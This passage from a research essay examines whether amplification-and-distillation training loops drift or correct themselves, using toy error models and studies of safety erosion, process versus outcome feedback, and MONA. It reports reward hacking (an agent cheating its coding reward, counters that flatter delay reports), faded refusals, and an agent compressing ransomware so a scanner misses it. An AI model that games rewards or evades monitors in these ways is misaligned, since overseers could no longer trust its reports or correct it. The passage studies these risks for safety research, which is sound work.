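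Splitting the toy model in two illustrates this. Suppose nine-tenths of each round's new departure is visible and corrected at c = 0.05, and the remaining tenth is hidden and never corrected. The visible part settles at 0.009/0.05 = 0.18. The hidden part grows by 0.001 per round, overtakes the visible part after 180 rounds, and reaches 1 after 1,000. Tests that detect only the visible part would stop showing any change long before then.

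The post concludes that the iterative route is nearly certain to fail, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. That evidence is a rough count of the flaws its author can imagine getting past every test, and the author admits that someone looking for flaws may overestimate the danger. It is hard to dispute the narrower point that a correction rate measured on visible faults can't be assumed to hold for hidden ones. Gradual rounds help less than one might hope, because a capable system that knows it is being tested for corrigibility can pass easily. Training against a bad example may also remove the behaviour that revealed a fault without removing the fault itself.

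### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that spread

The size of e also depends on how mistakes spread through the tree of consultations. Demski argued that HCH could tolerate independent errors but not one that spreads through the tree. He considered an error of that kind as bad as ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning. For instance, a wrong conclusion about how much people mind noise would affect every later judgment about routes, timetables and budgets.

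Suppose H puts a yes-or-no question to three copies of M and takes the majority answer, and the process repeats at every level of the tree. If p is the chance that each answer is wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

An error rate of 10% at the bottom level falls to 2.8% one level up and 0.23% at the level above that. If instead there is a 10% chance that all the copies share a false belief, the chance of a wrong answer is 10% at every level, however many copies H consults. Distillation then trains the next model on that answer.

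Independent mistakes therefore add almost nothing to e, as long as each copy is right more than half the time. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and these add to e in full. Shared mistakes also lower c, as when H took the copies' agreement about ridership as confirmation. H could reduce the overlap by consulting models with different training, or an older version of M, unless that version already had the fault.

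### Safety behaviour under repeated self-training

In Go, measuring a program's skill would reveal most of these problems. AlexMennen points out that people usually don't distinguish capability from alignment in a Go program, because both affect how often it wins. To separate them, he had to imagine a program that searches skilfully for positions to which its value network arbitrarily gives high scores. Amplification has no single measure that reflects both. M's answers can improve while x rises, and recent experiments on language models that train themselves found something close to this.

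In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) from different developers using two methods. One improves a model's mathematical reasoning on problems it generates, and the other has a model alternate between setting tasks and solving them. Neither method rewards or penalises safety. Over 500 training steps, they tracked how often each model refused 520 harmful requests. All three models' refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, and levelled off at about 70–75%.

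The toy model can roughly reproduce this curve with e = 0.15 percentage points per step and c = 0.006. The fit doesn't show that anything was correcting the models, because a falling e would also make the curve level off. Nothing in the training pushed them back toward refusing, and the curve may have flattened just because training had largely stopped changing how they responded to such requests.

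Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran the method of setting and solving tasks on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten. Safety declined gradually in both, which the researchers describe as cumulative erosion. In a separate experiment, they had a much larger coding model work through a set of software problems in three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned, without changing its weights. When given those notes, the model refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. So the loss doesn't require retraining, since notes about how to get tasks done were enough to cause it.

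Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that works like an added c. They identified the internal features that cause refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised any change in how those features respond. They report that this preserved refusals better than a reward model that scored safety, with little loss of capability. The penalty pulls the model back toward its original state, so it would also preserve any flaws in the original. It also works only if the same features keep causing refusals, and *SafeEvo* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will. It reports that as an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to be safer, the set of components responsible for refusals changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next, and that several different sets could produce refusals.

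None of these experiments tests amplification. No human or combined system wrote the training answers, and nobody was checking for drift during training, so the results mostly apply to cases where c is close to zero. They don't measure corrigibility either. Refusing a harmful request is different from accepting correction, and a model that does whatever its user says will refuse less. One computer-use agent that Shao and colleagues tested lost its ability to refuse in this way and began following harmful instructions. The experiments do show that a safety property nobody is maintaining can fade within a few hundred training steps while training improves something else.

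Researchers could test whether amplification corrects itself by running two identical copies of the loop and, in one round, altering a few of one copy's training answers so that they conceal a plan's drawbacks from H. They would then measure how often M conceals drawbacks in each copy over the following rounds. Both copies pick up the same new errors on average, so the difference between them isolates the correction. If c is 0.05, a planted difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 3.6 after 20 rounds. If it stays at 10, the loop isn't correcting anything, even if the rate of concealment in each copy looks steady. Repeating the test with larger faults would show whether the difference grows once the fault exceeds a certain size.

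## Whether developers would keep outcome feedback out of the loop

The training loop examined so far doesn't use the outcomes of the system's advice, but developers might add them. If systems that also train on outcomes do better work, developers who refuse to train on them will fall behind those who do. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then produce long-horizon optimization, whether or not training on approval alone would have.

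### The cost of judging an action before its results

Ngo called rating actions without seeing their results a significant handicap. An overseer who waits for results only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions produced it. People can judge a speech better after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a business idea better after someone has tried it. In Ngo's most demanding example, an agent builds a rocket in simulation. The overseer has to know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later in order to approve of the right ones when the agent makes them.

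He expected developers to do almost all outcome training in simulation, where attempts are easy to repeat, and thought they could continue it after release. Once an agent had worked for a month, they could reward it for the results of what it did at the start.

Shah replied that someone has to predict distant effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to rate one action. If the agent predicts them, developers have to trust it to choose what they would consider good, and he said nobody really knows how to ensure that. He would have the human predict the effects, perhaps with the agent's help. Ngo agreed that plans lasting years or decades need forecasts under any method.

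So they barely differ on a thirty-year rail plan, but they do differ on a timetable whose delays the city will know within a month. Competition would push developers to use outcome feedback on tasks like the timetable. That feedback can directly reward foresight only over periods that developers can practically simulate or wait for. Beyond those periods, the optimization horizon again depends on forecasts.

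An invented example illustrates how much quality could be lost without outcome feedback. Suppose a model drafts 100 timetables whose quality follows a bell curve. If the city could try them all and keep the best, that timetable would be on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If an overseer instead chose the timetable with the highest advance rating, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, it would be on average only 1.25 above the mean. The overseer would need about two million drafts to match the result of trying all 100.

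However, trying a timetable only gives the city a measurement, such as reported delays. If reported delays correlate at 0.4 with what the city cares about, choosing by them gives a timetable 1.0 above the mean, and the overseer's choice is better. How much excluding outcomes hurts performance therefore depends on how good the outcome measure is. It hurts a lot in Go, where the rules determine who won, but could help in transit.

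Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with their method, MONA, because it relied on foresight that surprised people. AlphaGo played the move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. MONA also collects less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, almost by definition.

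Shah answered in 2020 that the agent can still learn any strategy its amplified overseer would have come up with. An amplified overseer might well find Move 37 by having copies of the model play out the position many times. But it would then be choosing the move based on who wins those simulated games, which puts outcome feedback back into the loop.

The drawback of keeping outcome feedback out of the loop is also easier to see than the benefit. A developer who compared the two agents in MONA's coding experiment only by measured reward would have chosen the one that cheated.

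### What improve-and-distill methods learn from

Outcome feedback is already the usual way to train language models to reason. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes most current methods as learning from a single score per attempt, such as whether a program passes its tests. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at a problem. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, each token in those two gets 0.75 and each token in the rest gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every token gets zero and the model learns nothing. Since even the first token gets credit for the final result, the horizon is the whole attempt.

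Ngo had said he would think one-step training more competitive if assigning credit over long stretches turned out to be a major bottleneck for reinforcement learning. Hübotter and colleagues say it is a severe one. But they respond by getting more information out of the results, and their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works in four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or another attempt that succeeded.
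3. The same model, now given the feedback, rereads its attempt and works out how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training moves the model without the feedback toward those probabilities.

The credit for a token is

log [π(token | question, feedback, text so far) / π(token | question, text so far)]

This has the same form as the implicit critic that an observer can recover from two successive policies. Here, the improved policy is the model that has seen the feedback.

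With an 8-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO scored higher on biology with both models tested.

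SDPO is close to a round of amplification and distillation, but in these experiments the help comes from information about what happened rather than from more thinking by a human and copies of the model.

SDPO doesn't require feedback from outcomes. In one of the SDPO paper's illustrations, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." A person could write that comment without running the code. SDPO would work the same way with an overseer's criticisms, so developers who wanted to exclude outcomes could keep the method and change where the feedback comes from. They would lose the automatic checking that makes the feedback inexpensive and accurate.

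Some methods, such as SDPO, train each step only on its own mismatch with the teacher. Agrawal and colleagues report that their alternative, which also counts later mismatches, did better than SDPO and GRPO in science, coding and mathematics. Their method also uses a different loss, so counting later mismatches may not account for the whole gain.

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) train a temporary model very hard on one fixed batch of attempts, scored by their final results. They then use the log-ratio between that model and the original as a reward for each token when they train the real model. This log-ratio is an implicit critic, and it reflects long-run results because the temporary model learned from final results.

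### A robot with an explicit critic

*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, an October 2026 robotics study, is the closest recent counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. Its robot starts from demonstrations of moving one object at a time and learns to pack a whole shelf. A tree search tries sequences of moves in a physics simulator, and a value function learns to predict, for each move, the share of the branches explored after it that completed the task. If 10 of the 40 branches explored after placing a box on the left completed the task, the target for that move is 0.25.

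There were only 15 test tasks, so the policy's rise from 13.3% to 46.7% over two rounds of distillation corresponds to going from 2 successes to 7, and the gain from the better value function corresponds to going from 6 to 10. The search results are better evidence that the loop was improving itself: the number of complete plans found per 25 iterations rose about sixfold by the end, from 3.36 to 19.96.

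The critic, or value function, supplies much of the foresight. The policy learns from every move in the search that the robot could physically carry out, whether or not it led to success, and the value function ranks those moves. In a related stacking task, one arrangement works only if the robot places a pink mug first, because the mug supports a later object. The search gave that move a value of 0.99 and the alternatives 0.75.

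The researchers also tried a search that ranked partial plans only by how much of the objects' volume was on the shelf. It solved 28% of the training tasks and led to 6.7% success on the test tasks, compared with 100% and 80% for the full method. An overseer who judged each placement only by the space it filled would probably do about as badly, but one who understood packing would approve of leaving a gap for the largest box.

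None of these systems shows that an approval-only loop drifts, because developers deliberately train them on outcomes, using a program to check whether the shelf is full or the code passes. The robot's plans lengthen, as policy iteration predicts when the critic is trained on outcomes. The dispute is over whether an overseer's ratings would act as such a critic, and the robot provides no evidence on this because it has no overseer. These systems do support the claim about incentives, since researchers who want better performance keep getting it by training on outcomes.

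### Right answers and sound reasoning

Whether outcome feedback really beats judgments of each step is an older question. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, either on final answers alone (outcome feedback) or on the steps of the solution (process feedback). They then counted wrong answers, and also how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions and the researchers selected one, by majority vote or with a reward model that scores solutions:

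| Training | How they selected the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on predicted final success | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
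| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on ratings of each step | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as imitation, but needed labels of only one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. It also produced more bad reasoning. One solution used the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the correct number of face masks. The figures for wrong steps are rough because the human raters often disagreed.

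The last row matters most for amplification because it tests an improve-and-distill loop that chooses each step only by that step's own rating. At each point in a solution, the model proposed 96 possible next steps, and a reward model trained on human ratings picked the best. Training then distilled the finished solutions into the model. This loop did almost exactly as well as the one that used predictions of final success.

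It still used information about outcomes, however. The reward model for steps started from the parameters of one trained on final answers. The raters could see the correct solution, and they marked a step as a mistake if the correct answer could no longer be reached without undoing it. The researchers also ran five rounds and kept the one with the fewest wrong answers. So the result shows that one-step selection can be competitive when the ratings contain good information about where a step leads, but not that ratings can be that good without using outcomes.

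Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits other tasks. They warned that mathematics is unusually favorable to outcome feedback because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks, an undesired step can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. They also noted that process feedback needs people who understand the task, and named amplification as one way to help them understand it.

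Later work fits this rule but has blurred the distinction behind it. In the MONA experiments, agents could exploit the measured outcomes, and training on those outcomes produced worse programs. SDPO gives a separate signal for every token, which resembles very fine process feedback, but it derives that signal from test results. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic ways of scoring individual steps. Even when every step is rated, one has to know how the overseer arrived at the ratings to tell whether a loop is anchored to judgment.

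### How results could return to an approval loop

A developer could rate every action in advance and still let outcomes influence the model. This happens when the developer keeps whichever of several training runs scores best on a benchmark, as in the 2022 study. It also happens when the developer starts from a model shaped by earlier training. The Gemini model in MONA's coding experiment, for example, had already been heavily tuned on code, including with reinforcement learning. An approval loop built on such a model starts with whatever horizon the earlier training gave it.

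Outcomes can also affect training through what the overseer learns. Suppose an agent managing a transit system buys a delay counter that misses most delays, and the overseer mildly approves the purchase before seeing any results. Two years later, reported delays are low. Nobody rewards the agent retroactively, but the overseer now believes that such counters work and rates the next purchase highly. The agent is trained only on the approval given at the time of each purchase, but over several rounds this training reinforces whatever made the reports look good.

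Developers will have a good reason to let the overseer learn from results. Planners who overestimate ridership never find out if they don't see the results. Results can even shorten a horizon that was mistakenly long. On the five-stage railway, seeing one finished line would have corrected the overseer who thought it was worth 10 instead of 1. Outcome feedback is most dangerous where the overseer sees a flattering measurement and has no separate way to check it.

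Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They expect people to catch most reward hacking for now and advise more monitoring first. They would consider MONA sooner for a safety property where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable, because training against a weak monitor can make hacking harder to detect. In their example, an agent told to earn money discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary reinforcement learning then penalises the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

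Ngo thought one-step training might be useful as a way to commit overseers to keep watching, but he doubted that anyone would use it, because predicting the results of every action would take enormous effort. He was more enthusiastic about adding some one-step approval to training based mostly on outcomes.

A mixture may be what developers settle on, but it can lose much of the protection quickly. In the loan example, a hidden signal of nationality raises the accuracy of decisions by 0.3. Suppose the overseer makes no forecasts, recognises the signal with probability p, and then subtracts 1 point. If outcomes make up a share w of the training signal and approval the rest, the hidden signal changes the agent's average score by

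0.3w − p(1 − w)

If the overseer recognises the hidden signal 5% of the time (p = 5%), training favours the signal once outcomes make up more than about 14% of the total. If the overseer recognises it 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 40%.
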